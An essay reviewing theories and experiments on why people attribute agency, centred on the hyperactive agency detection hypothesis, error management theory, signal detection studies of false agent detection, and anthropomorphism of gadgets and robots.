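Fields starts from the need to recognise an object as one seen before. Someone who finds her cup in another room has to suppose either that something moved it or that it is a different cup. Fields proposes that infants know of hardly any unseen causes except agents, so they assume an agent by default, and that even adults need effort to replace the agent with a mechanism. This account is about explaining past events, so it is closer to the stopping-point hypothesis than the others so far. However, it holds that people stop at an agent because they do not know the mechanism, and it does not show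 that stopping there is useful.

Gibson's own account is about choosing partners for risky joint work such as hunting. If a hunter accidentally hits a companion with his spear, avoiding that hunter would mean losing a good partner. It would be a mistake, though, to trust a man who tries to keep a carcass for himself and shares it only because he can't defend it. Intentions predict future behaviour better than outcomes do in these cases. Gibson argues that moral blame was therefore sensitive to intentions from the beginning, since the ability to judge them already existed and would have been useful. Marcelo Fischborn dates the first judgements of moral responsibility to about 400,000 years ago and gives intention no part in deciding whom to punish at that stage. Gibson concedes that showing that a trait was available and useful may be very weak evidence that anyone used it.

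Studies of the Yasawans of Fiji, the Hadza of Tanzania and the Himba of Namibia and Angola challenge this view because they found that intention has little or no effect on adults' moral judgements. Gibson replies that children everywhere may start out caring about intentions and that some cultures later train them not to. This reply depends on experiments in which Western infants preferred a puppet that did harm by accident to one that tried to do harm and failed. The ManyBabies result doesn't test that finding directly, but the finding is harder to rely on if hundreds of infants show no preference even between helping and hindering. *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships* (2026) raises a further problem. An infant who sees one character help another may conclude that the two are close, which gives the infant little basis for predicting how the helper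 would treat a new partner.

Of these accounts, partner choice gives the best reason to stop an explanation at an agent. Someone deciding whether to hunt with a man again needs to know whether he meant to do what went wrong. If he did, his reasons matter less than whether he may do it again. If a gust of wind carried his spear, the explanation should continue past him to the wind. This is close to how people judged the businessman who upset the table, who drew attention away from the pigeon only when he acted deliberately.

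But the benefit still comes from predicting what the man will do next, as Gibson says. The dates are a greater problem for the idea that people came to attribute agency because it gave explanations a useful stopping point. If Gibson is right, our ancestors were distinguishing intentional acts from accidents millions of years before they blamed anyone, and they did so to deal with hyenas, hares and one another.

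## The hyperactive agency detection hypothesis

Running from a hyena that isn't there wastes a few minutes, but missing a real one can be fatal. The anthropologist Stewart Guthrie based a theory of religion on this difference in consequences. The psychologist Justin Barrett developed part of that theory into the hypothesis that people have a hyperactive agency detection device (HADD), which errs on the side of seeing agents. The difference in consequences is a good reason to run from a strange noise, but less clearly a reason to believe that an agent made it, or to go on believing in that agent for years.

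### From anthropomorphism to HADD

Guthrie came to the subject while writing about a modern Japanese religious movement. He thought the main thing it shared with other religions was anthropomorphism, the attribution of human characteristics to nonhuman things. According to The Religious Studies Project, his paper "A cognitive theory of religion" (1980) treated religion as systematic anthropomorphism. In *Faces in the Clouds* (1993), Guthrie extended the argument to everyday perception, art and science.

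He rejected two standard explanations of why people anthropomorphise. One is that it comforts them, but many of the beings they imagine are frightening. The other is that they use what they know best, themselves, to explain unfamiliar things, but he doubted that people know themselves any more reliably than they know other things.

Guthrie himself explains perception as a bet. Sights and sounds are ambiguous, so people guess what is there, and the best guess is whatever would matter most if it were there, usually a person or an animal. A hiker loses little by mistaking a boulder for a bear but may be killed after mistaking a bear for a boulder. Guthrie compares this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because they lose little if wrong and may gain eternal reward if right. Guthrie's bet covers opportunities as well as dangers, since someone who sees a thing as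 alive can stalk it, and someone who sees it as a person can try to befriend it.

Barrett introduced the hyperactive agency detection device in *Exploring the natural foundations of religion* (2000) to give a more precise account of the mental process involved, and developed the idea in a book four years later. In *Cognitive Science of Religion* (2007), he describes it as the system that detects intentional agents. It doesn't need a human shape or much information to do so. He cites experiments suggesting that infants in their first five months will treat coloured discs as agents if the discs move by themselves in a way that seems purposeful.

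People often discuss HADD as a single idea, but it combines five claims:

- People have a mechanism dedicated to detecting agents.
- This mechanism over-detects, so people often sense an agent where there is none.
- Natural selection favoured over-detection, because misses cost more than false alarms.
- False detections gave rise to belief in gods and spirits.
- False detections help to maintain belief in gods and spirits.

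People's skill at spotting a chase shows that they can detect agents, but not that they have a single device for it. In *What's HIDD'n in the HADD?*, Lisdorf (2007) argues that the brain does not work the way the hypothesis requires. Writers have also attributed very different responses to the device, from reactions to moving dots to a vague sense that someone is in the room.

The claim that people over-detect agents has a weak and a strong version. Barrett calls the device hypersensitive at least in the weak sense that it works from very little information. But someone who recognises a friend by her footsteps also works from little information and may nearly always be right. The hypothesis depends on the strong version, that people sense agents more often than the evidence warrants. Barrett does not say whether people who sense gods or ghosts are mistaken, because that depends on whether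 gods and ghosts exist.

### When fleeing pays

The argument from the relative harm of different mistakes belongs to error management theory, which says that selection favours the less harmful kind of mistake, even if mistakes become more frequent. Martie Haselton and David Buss introduced the theory in 2000 to explain errors in courtship, such as men overestimating women's sexual interest. *The Paranoid Optimist* (Haselton and Nettle, 2006) extended it to many other biases. *The evolution of error* (Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues, 2013) illustrates it with smoke alarms. Manufacturers make them so sensitive that burnt toast sets them off, because a missed fire is far worse than a false alarm.

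Suppose that someone hears a rustle in the grass, and the probability that a predator made it is p. If she flees and there is no predator, she pays a cost F in lost time and energy. If she stays and there is a predator, she is worse off by M than if she had fled. The expected cost of fleeing is therefore (1 − p)F, and the expected cost of staying is pM. Fleeing pays when

pM > (1 − p)F, which is the same as p > F/(F + M).

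If F = 1 and M = 1000, the threshold is 1/1001, or about 0.001. If one rustle in 200 comes from a predator, then p = 0.005, which is five times the threshold. She should flee every time, although 199 of every 200 alarms will be false. The table shows the total loss from each policy over 2,000 rustles.

| Rustles that are predators | Cost of always fleeing | Cost of never fleeing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 1,900 | 100,000 |
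| 1 in 200 | 1,990 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 1,999 | 1,000 |

In the last row, predators are so rare that ignoring the rustles does less harm than fleeing. The argument therefore does not imply that an animal should flee from everything. It also depends on false alarms doing little harm, but an animal that keeps abandoning its food may starve.

The two errors need not differ as much as in this example for it to be right to act on something that is probably not there. *The Subtleties of Error Management* (McKay and Efferson, 2010) gives the threshold as 1/(1 + z), where z is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm (M/F here). When the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. It falls to 0.2 when a miss is four times as bad, and increasing the ratio from four to a thousand lowers it by only about another 0.2.

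### Caution without false belief

This calculation determines what the listener should do, but HADD is also about what she believes. Someone who correctly believes that p = 0.005 can flee from every rustle just as fast as someone who is sure that each one is a leopard. McKay and Efferson's main objection to error management theory is that many of its supporters confuse these two cases. They point out that Haselton and Nettle define adopting a belief as "behaving or reasoning as if the corresponding proposition were true". By that definition, anyone who runs has adopted the belief that there is a predator, even if she thinks there almost certainly isn't one.

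For McKay and Efferson, someone has a behavioural bias if she makes one kind of error more often than the other, and a cognitive bias if her beliefs depart systematically from what the evidence supports. In one of their examples, a man in a bar thinks it worth approaching a woman if there is at least a 1 per cent chance that she is interested. If he knows that 2 per cent of women are interested, he will approach every woman and 98 per cent will turn him down, so his behaviour is strongly biased even though his beliefs are accurate.

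Accurate beliefs also have an advantage, because one belief can guide several decisions in which mistakes do different amounts of harm. Suppose the listener must also decide whether to throw her only spear into the grass. If losing the spear for nothing is as bad as letting an animal escape, she should throw it only when p is above 0.5. A listener who believes that p = 0.005 runs and keeps her spear, while one who is sure that there is an animal throws hers, and 199 times out of 200 no animal is there.

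McKay and Efferson accept that biased beliefs could still have evolved if something prevented accurate ones. For example, people tend to hear an approaching object as arriving sooner than it does. It would be best to judge the arrival time correctly and move early, but if the brain cannot judge it correctly, an estimate that is too early is safer than one that is too late. Error management theory therefore needs to explain what stops people from forming accurate beliefs.

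Their distinction also affects what would count as evidence for HADD. People who jump at noises in a dark wood may overestimate the chance that someone is there, or they may estimate it correctly but care a great deal about not missing someone. To tell these apart, an experiment has to make biased and accurate beliefs lead to different behaviour. One way is to penalise false alarms and misses equally and reward people for being right.

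### Cheap rules and superstitious mice

Johnson, Haselton and colleagues offer several reasons why selection might have produced biased beliefs anyway. People often cannot keep track of how likely each error is or how much harm it would do, and working this out on the spot would take effort and introduce new errors. A bias might have needed fewer brain resources, worked faster, or evolved more easily from existing mechanisms. It might also have been the best design selection could reach, since evolution cannot get to a better one if all the intermediate steps would leave animals worse off.

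These suggestions are reasonable, but Johnson and colleagues mostly present them as things that might have happened. Some of the suggestions also don't favour a biased belief over a simple rule for action. Following the rule "run when the grass rustles" is faster and takes less mental effort than concluding that a predator is there and then deciding to run. A belief is more flexible than such a rule, because the same belief can lead someone to run, climb a tree or warn her companions. But if the belief is usually false, it will mislead her in decisions like the one about the spear.

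The first claim in the list above makes the problem harder. One possible constraint is that the brain does many jobs with the same machinery, so becoming more accurate at one makes it worse at another. McKay and Efferson observe that this fits poorly with evolutionary psychologists' usual view of the mind as a collection of specialised modules, because selection should be free to improve a module that works independently. A device dedicated to detecting agents would be such a module. They suggest that the large amount of resources the necessary brain circuits require might be a better explanation, but leave others to evaluate it.

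Johnson and colleagues also cite a 2009 mathematical model of superstition by the biologists Kevin Foster and Hanna Kokko. In this model, an animal is superstitious if it acts as though one event caused another when it didn't. Inside Science gives the example of a mouse that dives underground at every rustle because it cannot tell a cat from the wind. Selection can favour such a mouse if its rare correct responses bring a large enough benefit. According to Johnson and colleagues, the bias evolves only when the association between the two events is moderate. This makes sense because a mouse does best to ignore rustles that almost never mean a cat, and makes few mistakes by fleeing if they nearly always do.

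Kevin Abbott and Thomas Sherratt later added learning to the model. They used a "two-armed bandit", a problem in which a gambler repeatedly chooses between two slot machines and can judge them only by what they have paid out so far. An animal in this position may keep doing something useless because testing whether it works would not be worthwhile.

Both models show that frequent mistakes about causes can be part of a good strategy. But they do not resolve McKay and Efferson's objection, because Foster and Kokko deliberately modelled what animals do and made no assumptions about what they believe. Johnson and colleagues consider this a strength, since the reasoning applies to any organism, including bacteria. For the same reason, the model cannot explain why anyone believes in spirits. The model also covers causes in general, and a mouse could learn to treat a rustle as dangerous without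 taking it for a sign of an agent.

### From a false alarm to a god

Even if people do form false beliefs about agents in the grass, most of these beliefs last only seconds, whereas people may believe in a god all their lives. Guthrie recalls walking through a downpour when a sideways burst of water hit his legs, and he felt indignant at how unfair the rain was. Then he saw that the water came from a lawn sprinkler.

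A false alarm does little harm partly because people correct it so quickly. Suppose hearing a rustle led a person to make offerings to a spirit, losing one unit a day for three years. The loss from a false alarm, F, would then be 1,095 instead of 1. With the loss from a miss, M, still at 1,000, the threshold would rise from about 0.001 to 0.52, and the person should believe in the spirit only if it probably exists. The small loss from running away needlessly therefore cannot justify a lasting belief.

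A lasting belief might bring benefits of its own. Johnson has argued elsewhere that people who think a supernatural being will see and punish their offences may avoid the bad consequences of committing them. But that argument would work just as well if people first learned about the being from their parents rather than inferring it from a noise in the grass.

In a chapter quoted by the blog Vridar (2020), Barrett says that HADD first produces a non-reflective (automatic) belief that an agent is present. Theory of mind, the ability to reason about mental states, then adds beliefs about the agent. Willard and Russell-Wilks object that the second step does not fit the predator explanation, because a listener who detects an agent in order to escape it should run, and working out what it wants would only slow her down. They add that many gods have no body to make a noise or leave a track, so nobody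 could mistake a rustle for one the way people mistake a boulder for a bear.

Barrett and Lanman (2008), in *The science of religious beliefs*, accept that people do not invent a spirit whenever the wind blows. Their explanation, as reported by Willard and Russell-Wilks, is that people usually override or reject the detection of agency and only occasionally elaborate it into a supernatural agent.

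"Only occasionally" might be often enough. Suppose that each person in a society of 1,000 has ten false alarms a year, and that one in 100,000 of these false alarms leads to a story about a new spirit. There would be ten such stories in a century, and a religion may need only one that spreads. With half as many false alarms, there would still be five. On this version of the hypothesis, an ordinary detector that sometimes makes mistakes could also lead to a religion, so the device's hyperactivity explains very little. Willard and Russell-Wilks point out that we would then need to explain why people elaborate a few of their mistakes and dismiss the rest. They think the answer is people's wish to explain important events, which may not involve detecting anything.

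Part of Barrett's answer is about memory. The anthropologist Pascal Boyer proposed that people remember and repeat an idea best if it violates just one or two of their ordinary expectations. A dog that can walk through walls is easier to remember than a brown dog, or than a metal dog that walks through walls, gives birth to chickens and experiences time backwards. Barrett cites Lisdorf's study of 354 prodigies (strange events that the Romans recorded as omens). Most violated some ordinary expectation, and 99 per cent of those violated only one. In experiments by Barrett and Melanie Nyhof, people retold ideas of this kind more faithfully than ideas that were merely odd, and the advantage was larger after three months. These findings may explain why a story about an invisible person spreads once somebody tells it. Agency detection has no special role in this explanation, since a story about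 a wall-walking dog could start as a joke.

Barrett suggests two ways detections might contribute to religion. A person who cannot dismiss the feeling that someone was there may come up with a new god to account for it. A person who already knows about a god may have such an experience and come to believe in the god more firmly, or tell more people about it. Willard and Russell-Wilks discuss a 2024 review in which Atkinson argues that critics have mistakenly rejected HADD because they confused the origin of religion with its maintenance. He thinks error management can support using HADD to explain both. Willard and Russell-Wilks disagree. In their view, researchers understood the claim about origins, and turned to maintenance to rescue the theory when they found no good evidence that people over-detect agents.

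Atkinson's distinction is useful even if he is wrong about the critics, because an odd experience can strengthen a belief far more easily than it can create one. Suppose a creak on the stairs is twice as likely if a house has a ghost as if it doesn't. Someone who already gives the ghost a probability of 0.5 should raise it to 0.67 after hearing the creak. Someone who starts at 0.001 should raise it only to about 0.002, and will probably think the floorboards caused it. Neither listener needs to be biased to respond this way. The first takes the creak more seriously because of what she already believed, which may have come from what other people told her about the house.

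*Seeking the Supernatural*, by Van Leeuwen and van Elk (2019), builds a rival theory on this order of events. It separates general religious beliefs, such as that God exists, from personal ones, such as that God appeared to me last night. People acquire the general beliefs mostly from their culture, then use feelings that an agent is present, and similar experiences, to form the personal ones. On this theory, a person who senses a spirit in the house usually believed in spirits already, and someone brought up without such beliefs would be more likely to check the stairs.

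## Experiments on false detection of agents

If most people who sense a spirit already believed in spirits, belief may cause false detections rather than result from them. Psychologists have tested this idea and the more basic claim that people sense agents more often than the evidence warrants. Counting false alarms cannot establish that claim, because everyone makes them when a task is hard.

### Poor discrimination and bias

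Suppose people watch 200 short films of moving dots, 100 of which contain a walking figure. A "yes" answer is a hit if the film contains a walker and a false alarm if it doesn't. A "no" answer is a miss if the film contains a walker and a correct rejection if it doesn't. The table gives invented results for four viewers.

| Viewer | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections | Sensitivity (d′) | Bias (c) |
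|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 84 | 16 | 16 | 84 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Ben | 93 | 7 | 31 | 69 | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| Clara | 69 | 31 | 31 | 69 | 1.0 | 0 |
| David | 69 | 31 | 7 | 93 | 2.0 | +0.5 |

The last two columns come from signal detection theory. Sensitivity measures how well someone can tell the two kinds of film apart, and bias measures which answer she favours when unsure:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

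c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A negative c means a bias towards answering "yes".

Ben and Clara both report 31 walkers that aren't there, but for different reasons. Ben can tell the films apart as well as Anna can, but he says "yes" when in doubt. Clara is worse at telling them apart, and she misses as many walkers as she imagines. The HADD hypothesis predicts that most people are like Ben.

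Over-detection brings no advantage in this design. Walkers appear in half the films and both mistakes are equally bad, so a viewer gets the most answers right with a c of 0. But c cannot show whether Ben sees a walker or only guesses that there is one.

### Does fear produce more agents?

If over-detection evolved as protection against predators, one might expect more of it when people feel threatened. *The boundary conditions of the hypersensitive agency detection device* (Maij, van Schie and van Elk, 2019) reports six experiments that tested this with 233 people, most of them students. In four of the experiments, participants watched films and looked for a walking figure made of 12 white dots among 48, 96 or 192 distracting dots. They saw threatening pictures, such as a snake or a gun, before some of the films in two of these experiments, and heard horror music during some of the films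 in the other two. In a fifth experiment, participants listened to the same music while judging whether geometrical figures were moving intentionally. In the last, they explored a dark basement or a desert in virtual reality while listening for voices in white noise.

Threat did not significantly change the bias in any of the six experiments. In the five with walkers or voices, participants leaned towards answering that nobody was there. They still reported an agent in about 26 per cent of the trials without one, which would look like over-detection if only false alarms were counted.

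The experiment with geometrical figures was the exception. People saw intention in 96 per cent of the films designed to show it, 10 per cent of those in which figures bounced off each other mechanically, and 55 per cent of those with random movement. Overall they leaned very slightly towards "intentional". However, the experimenters had kept the randomly moving figures from touching, so the figures may have seemed to be avoiding one another.

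The threats were also mild. In one experiment, the snakes and guns made people no more anxious than pictures of dirty toilets and cockroaches. Even the basement produced an average anxiety of only 2.82 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.80 for the desert. The threats were also unrelated to the walkers or voices that people were trying to detect.

Szymanek, Nenadalová and Van Leeuwen (2024), in *Revisiting Feeling of Threat and Agency Detection*, made the agents themselves the threat. Their participants walked through a foggy virtual forest for five minutes and pressed a button whenever they detected one of the beings that supposedly lived there, though the forest was empty. Among the 199 people in the final sample, those told that the beings were hostile pressed the button 4.89 times on average, and those told that they were neutral pressed it 3.08 times. The difference was not quite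 statistically significant (p = 0.060), but a further test could not rule out an effect large enough to matter, so the result is inconclusive. Two earlier sets of experiments, by Nieuwboer and colleagues and by van Elk, had found that threat increases agency detection.

More anxious participants also pressed the button more often (r = 0.24). But they reported their anxiety after the walk, so the false detections may have caused it. Most of the detections came from sounds, and some people realised later that they had heard their own virtual footsteps.

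### Expecting company

Expectations have a much clearer effect than threat. Andersen, Schjødt and colleagues (2019), in *Agency detection in predictive minds*, also used an empty virtual forest. They told some participants that they had a 95 per cent chance of detecting at least one being, and others that the chance was 5 per cent. Everyone explored the forest in both clear weather and thick mist. People with high expectations were much more likely to make false detections. Mist also increased false detections, but by much less.

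The forest in this design contained no agents for participants to miss, so the design cannot separate bias from sensitivity. *Effects of expectations and sensory unreliability on voice detection* (Szymanek, Homan and colleagues, 2024) solved this problem by using recordings that sometimes contained an agent. Blindfolded participants listened to 120 five-second recordings of a forest at night. In half of them a man spoke an invented word, and half of each kind had added white noise. The experimenters told one group that 75 per cent of the recordings contained a voice and the other group that 25 per cent did. The table shows the average number of errors among the 104 people analysed, each of whom heard 30 recordings with a voice and 30 without at each noise level.

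| What listeners expected | Recordings | Voices missed | Voices falsely heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% with voices | No added noise | 1.77 | 3.96 |
| 75% with voices | White noise | 7.68 | 5.80 |
| 25% with voices | No added noise | 2.16 | 2.04 |
| 25% with voices | White noise | 11.60 | 2.44 |

Listeners who expected more voices heard more of the real ones and more imaginary ones. Their sensitivity did not differ detectably from the other group's, so the expectation changed their bias. The effect of expectation was about twice as large in white noise.

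The noise mainly made people miss voices. Across all 104 listeners, it raised misses from 408 to 1,990, but false alarms only from 632 to 870. Advocates of HADD have usually claimed that ambiguous sights and sounds trigger the device. In the noisy recordings here, even people who expected a voice three times out of four missed more voices than they falsely heard.

Szymanek, Senderecka and Hohol (2026), in *I see moving people*, found the same pattern in 74 people who looked for walkers made of dots in films. Participants who expected walkers in 75 per cent of the films said "yes" more readily than those who expected them in 25 per cent. The gap was widest when the films had the most distracting dots, although adding these dots made participants in general more inclined to say "no".

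Relying more on expectations when the evidence is poor is not a fault in reasoning. If both errors are equally bad, the bias that produces the most correct answers is

c = ln[P(no walker) / P(walker)] / d′

If a viewer believes that 75 per cent of the films contain a walker, her best c is ln(0.25/0.75)/d′, or about −1.10/d′. This is −0.55 when d′ is 2, and −1.10 when noise has reduced d′ to 1. She will make many false alarms, but only because the experimenters misled her about the odds.

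The same calculation suggests a less interesting explanation of the results, which is that participants who could make out nothing in the noisiest films may have answered according to the odds they had heard, without any impression of seeing someone. Szymanek, Senderecka and Hohol acknowledge this possibility and recommend adding a group that knows the true proportion. They also found that the instructions had no detectable effect on the 26 people who had guessed the purpose of the experiment by halfway through. This makes it less likely that the others were just trying to please the experimenters, but they could still have been answering from the odds.

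### Faces and voices that aren't there

Illusory faces are better evidence that people can seem to perceive an agent, because most people can check this for themselves by looking at an electrical socket. According to *Seeking the Supernatural*, people in some experiments reported faces even in pure visual noise, in 30 to 40 per cent of the images, though individuals differed greatly.

The brain seems to correct the illusion of a face quickly. Susan Wardle and colleagues found that the brain's response to an object with an illusory face at first resembles its response to a real face, but within about a quarter of a second becomes more like its response to an ordinary object. People can still see a face in an electrical socket after that, but they don't believe the socket is looking at them. Illusory faces therefore support the claim that people easily make false detections, but they also make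 it harder to see how such detections could lead to lasting beliefs.

People hear illusory voices too. In the White Christmas effect, named after the song, listeners who expect a voice behind a masking noise report hearing one when there is only noise. *I'm whispering a white Christmas* (2025) reports more of these false voices when the masking noise was the babble of several talkers than when it was random noise with the same mix of frequencies as speech. The illusion apparently depends on both expectation and how plausibly the noise could be hiding a voice.

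### Believers and sceptics

If false detections and belief in spirits reinforce each other, believers should make more false detections than sceptics. Andersen's *Predictive coding in agency detection* (2017) reviews four papers and finds mixed evidence. In one, by Riekki and colleagues, religious and paranormal believers were more likely than sceptics to report faces where there were none in pictures of scenery and artefacts. In another, van Elk found that paranormal believers were more prone to see walkers among moving dots at low and medium levels of noise, but not at high levels. In his later experiment, believers were more accurate than sceptics at telling faces from houses. Van Elk and colleagues found that religiosity was related to agency detection in only three of five experiments.

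Recent studies have mostly found no relation between supernatural belief and false detection of agents. Belief did not predict bias in the experiments on threat by Maij and colleagues or in the experiment on voices, and it had no clear association with bias in the 2026 experiment on walkers. Religiosity was also unrelated to the number of button presses in the forest with supposedly hostile beings. *VR study shows how easy it is to get people to incorrectly* (Dolan, 2020) describes another virtual-reality experiment. People with stronger beliefs in supernatural agents did not make more false detections in it, although certain superstitions may have been associated with false detections.

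These null results are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because few participants were very religious. In the experiments by Maij and colleagues for which the researchers reported religiosity on a scale of 1 to 7, the average ranged from 1.4 to 2.6. A correlation with religiosity is hard to detect when nearly everyone scores at the low end of the scale.

Even a reliable difference between believers and sceptics in detecting agents would not show whether the belief or the detection came first. Experimenters have tried to find out by manipulating one and measuring the other. *Seeking the Supernatural* describes unpublished experiments in which people answered questions about their religious beliefs after or while seeing a picture of a pair of eyes, a cue that someone is present. The eyes did not make them report stronger beliefs. Reading words such as "God", "angel" and "devil" did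 not make people detect more agents, though words about humans did in some experiments. Neither result is surprising, because a picture of eyes is unlikely to change a lifelong conviction and reading the word "angel" gives people no reason to expect an angel in the next film.

### Two theories that put belief first

Andersen explains false detections with predictive coding, a general theory of perception which holds that the brain constantly predicts what the senses are about to register. When a prediction fails, the brain uses the mismatch, called a prediction error, to revise its guess about what is out there. If it expects the input to be unreliable, as in mist, it gives the mismatch less weight and relies more on its original expectation.

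Suppose a woman in a forest sees a dark upright shape that is actually a tree stump. In clear weather, what she sees is 20 times as likely if the shape is a stump as if it is a person. In mist, it is only 1.5 times as likely. Bayes' rule then gives the probability she should assign to the shape being a person.

| Her expectation that such a shape is a person | In clear weather | In mist |
|---|---|---|
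| 0.05 | 0.003 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.40 |

Neither high expectation nor mist has much effect alone, but together they make a false detection quite likely. Andersen argues that religions supply the expectations by teaching people where and when they might meet a spirit. These places are often dim, smoky or full of strange sounds. On this account, people need no special device to detect agents and have no general tendency to over-detect them.

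Andersen also objects that advocates of HADD never specified how it works, so they cannot explain how it could be active enough to make people perceive spirits everywhere and still accurate enough for people to hunt large game together, which requires knowing where everyone is.

Andersen's own theory is loose in some of the same ways. A predictive brain could also have evolved to start with a high probability that agents are present, at least in dangerous places. Szymanek, Nenadalová and Van Leeuwen discuss this idea under the name "hyperprior", and it would preserve much of HADD in Bayesian terms. Distinguishing it from Andersen's view would require measuring what people detect when they have been given no particular expectation. The experiments on expectation compared only high with low expectations, so they show that expectations matter but not what people expect by default.

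Van Leeuwen and van Elk's interactive religious experience model, from *Seeking the Supernatural*, adds that people who already believe in a god choose situations that are likely to make them feel its presence. A believer might kneel before a statue in a dim cathedral, feel that someone is there, and conclude that Mary was listening to her. That conclusion is separate from the feeling, which Van Leeuwen and van Elk call an intuition. An intuition is a brief experience that a person may or may not accept, as when someone flinches from a snake she knows is rubber.

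Brain imaging provides some indirect support. In one experiment, areas involved in thinking about other people's minds were more active when believers improvised a prayer than when they recited a set prayer or a nursery rhyme, or told Santa Claus what they wanted. This suggests that they treated God as someone with thoughts of his own, but not that they prayed in order to feel his presence. The forest experiments couldn't test the model's most distinctive prediction, which is about where people choose to go, because the experimenters put everyone in the forest.

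Both theories say that belief is a cause of detection, and the effect of expectations supports this claim. But the effect doesn't refute every version of HADD, because Barrett and Lanman had proposed that hearing about ghosts makes the device more sensitive. Like Barrett, Andersen and colleagues suggest that false detections may strengthen existing beliefs.

### Which parts of HADD are in trouble

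The evidence supports some of the five claims that make up HADD better than others. The claim that there is a single device now looks doubtful, though more because of brain research than these experiments. Van Leeuwen and van Elk point out that different brain areas respond to faces, bodies, movement and voices. Even the best-known face area may not be only for faces, since it also responds to birds in bird experts. The claim could still be true if "device" meant a collection of abilities, but then there would be less reason to expect them all to err in the same direction.

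The results count most directly against the claim that people over-detect agents in general. Participants usually leaned towards answering "no agent", and noise tended to strengthen that lean or leave it unchanged. A defender of HADD can reply that laboratory threats are mild and that nobody in these experiments had anything to lose by missing a walker. This is a good reply if HADD only makes people cautious, but a weaker one if it gives them false beliefs, because false beliefs should affect their answers even when nothing is at stake.

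Another possible reply is that agents are more common in the experiments than in daily life. Suppose that only 5 per cent of the vague shapes someone meets in daily life are people, but that she acts as if 25 per cent were. She therefore over-detects people in daily life. If she brings the same expectation to an experiment in which half the films contain a walker, the formula above gives her a c of +0.55 when d′ is 2, and she will appear to under-detect them. To find out whether people are like this, researchers would need to know how often the shapes and noises of ordinary life come from agents, which none of these experiments measured.

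Szymanek, Nenadalová and Van Leeuwen note that a mechanism could have evolved to protect people from predators without becoming more active when they are afraid. It might work the same way all the time, as a smoke alarm does. A failure to find an effect of fear therefore counts against the version of the evolutionary claim in which fear makes the mechanism more active, but not against others.

The claim that false detections gave rise to the first gods is almost untested. Students who grew up hearing about gods and ghosts cannot show how people would have explained a strange noise before anyone told such stories. The claim that false detections help maintain belief is easier to test, because it is about people alive now. But the experiments measured belief only once, usually within an hour of the detection task, and a belief might take months to strengthen as someone thinks about an experience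 and tells others about it. A better test would measure people's beliefs before they visited a supposedly haunted house and again a year later, and compare those who sensed a presence there with those who did not.

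## Attributing minds to explain what has no known mechanism

People blame spirits for droughts and illnesses as well as for noises they might mistake for a person. Willard and Russell-Wilks therefore trace belief in gods and spirits to explanation instead of perception. They propose that people attribute a mind to something that matters to them when they know of no simpler cause for what it does. Their proposal is closer to the stopping-point hypothesis than the predator argument is, because it holds that people attribute minds to explain events rather than to escape predators.

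### From a storm to a religion

Suppose an unusually bad storm destroys a village's crops. The villagers want to know why, and would rather accept a doubtful explanation than have none. They know nothing about air pressure, but they know that angry people break things, so they conclude that someone who controls the weather is angry. People can placate someone who is angry, so the explanation also gives them something to do, and they make an offering. Very bad storms are rare, so the next one is probably milder, which makes the offering seem to have worked.

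Later generations ask what angers this being and add rules about how to behave. Some of these rules may do good. Willard and Russell-Wilks imagine people who think that a spirit of disease spares clean households. They clean their homes, fewer of them fall ill, and they take this as evidence that the spirit exists.

The proposal predicts that people will attribute minds mostly to things that are important and hard to explain, whether or not those things look or move like agents. It also predicts that people will do this less as mechanical explanations spread. HADD gives no obvious reason to expect this decline, since learning meteorology doesn't change people's sight or hearing.

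The proposal assumes that people can already reason about minds. It could explain why they extended this ability from their neighbours to the weather, but not why they have it. It also does not imply that people who understand minds better will believe more in gods. Researchers have found only a weak and unreliable link between this skill and belief in gods, which makes sense if having an ability is different from being inclined to use it.

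### Gadgets that misbehave

Much of the experimental evidence comes from research on anthropomorphism. Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo's *On seeing human* (2007) proposes that people are more likely to attribute human characteristics to nonhuman things when their knowledge of people comes readily to mind and seems to apply, when they want to understand and control what is around them (effectance motivation), and when they want company. In Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*, Epley illustrates effectance motivation with a car. A driver has nothing to work out when the car starts, but when it doesn't, "then you give it a mind".

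In 2010 Adam Waytz, Carey Morewedge and colleagues published six experiments on effectance motivation. The table draws on Waytz's *Making Meaning by Seeing Human* (2013) and a programmer's blog post, *Object Thinking* (2012), which both describe the experiments.

| What participants did | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| Reported how often their own computers went wrong, and how far the computers seemed to have minds, or beliefs and desires | The more often a computer went wrong, the more mind its owner attributed to it |
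| Read about gadgets whose descriptions made the same functions seem either within or outside the user's control | People attributed more mind to gadgets outside the user's control |
| Rated gadgets like these in a brain scanner | Brain areas involved in thinking about minds were more active for unpredictable gadgets |
| Asked a robot yes-or-no questions, which it answered with "yes" and "no" equally often, mostly "yes" or mostly "no" | People attributed more mind to the robot with evenly mixed answers |
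| Watched videos of a robot and guessed what it would do next, some of them for $1 per correct guess | People who could earn money attributed more mind to the robot |
| Described two of four things (a puppy, a robot, a mobile alarm clock and some moving shapes) in human terms, and the other two objectively | People felt better able to understand and predict the things they had described in human terms |

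The computer result is only a correlation, and people who think of a computer as having a mind may be quicker to remember its failures. The question-and-answer experiment gives better evidence that the robot's behaviour made the difference, because participants were randomly assigned to the different robots. But a robot that mostly says "no" may seem to be ignoring the questions, while one that gives mixed answers may seem to be considering them. People might have attributed more mind to the second robot because it seemed responsive, rather than because they couldn't predict its answers.

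The experiment with money avoids this problem, since everyone watched the same robot. It supports the idea that people attribute minds when they want to predict something, though the prospect of payment may also have made participants watch more closely.

Waytz and colleagues used the brain scans to check whether people were only speaking figuratively, as when someone complains that the printer hates her, and the results suggest that they weren't. But the area that responded most, in the medial prefrontal cortex, isn't used only for thinking about minds, so its activity can't prove that anyone believed a gadget had a mind.

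The last experiment is the most relevant to whether attributing a mind is useful, but it measured only how well people felt they could predict things. Waytz asks whether they gain real mastery or just "illusions of control", and whether treating a chess computer or a cancer as human would make someone more likely to beat it. Treating the chess computer as human probably would help, because its programmers built it to win. A cancer isn't trying to do anything, so someone could feel that she understood it without predicting it any better.

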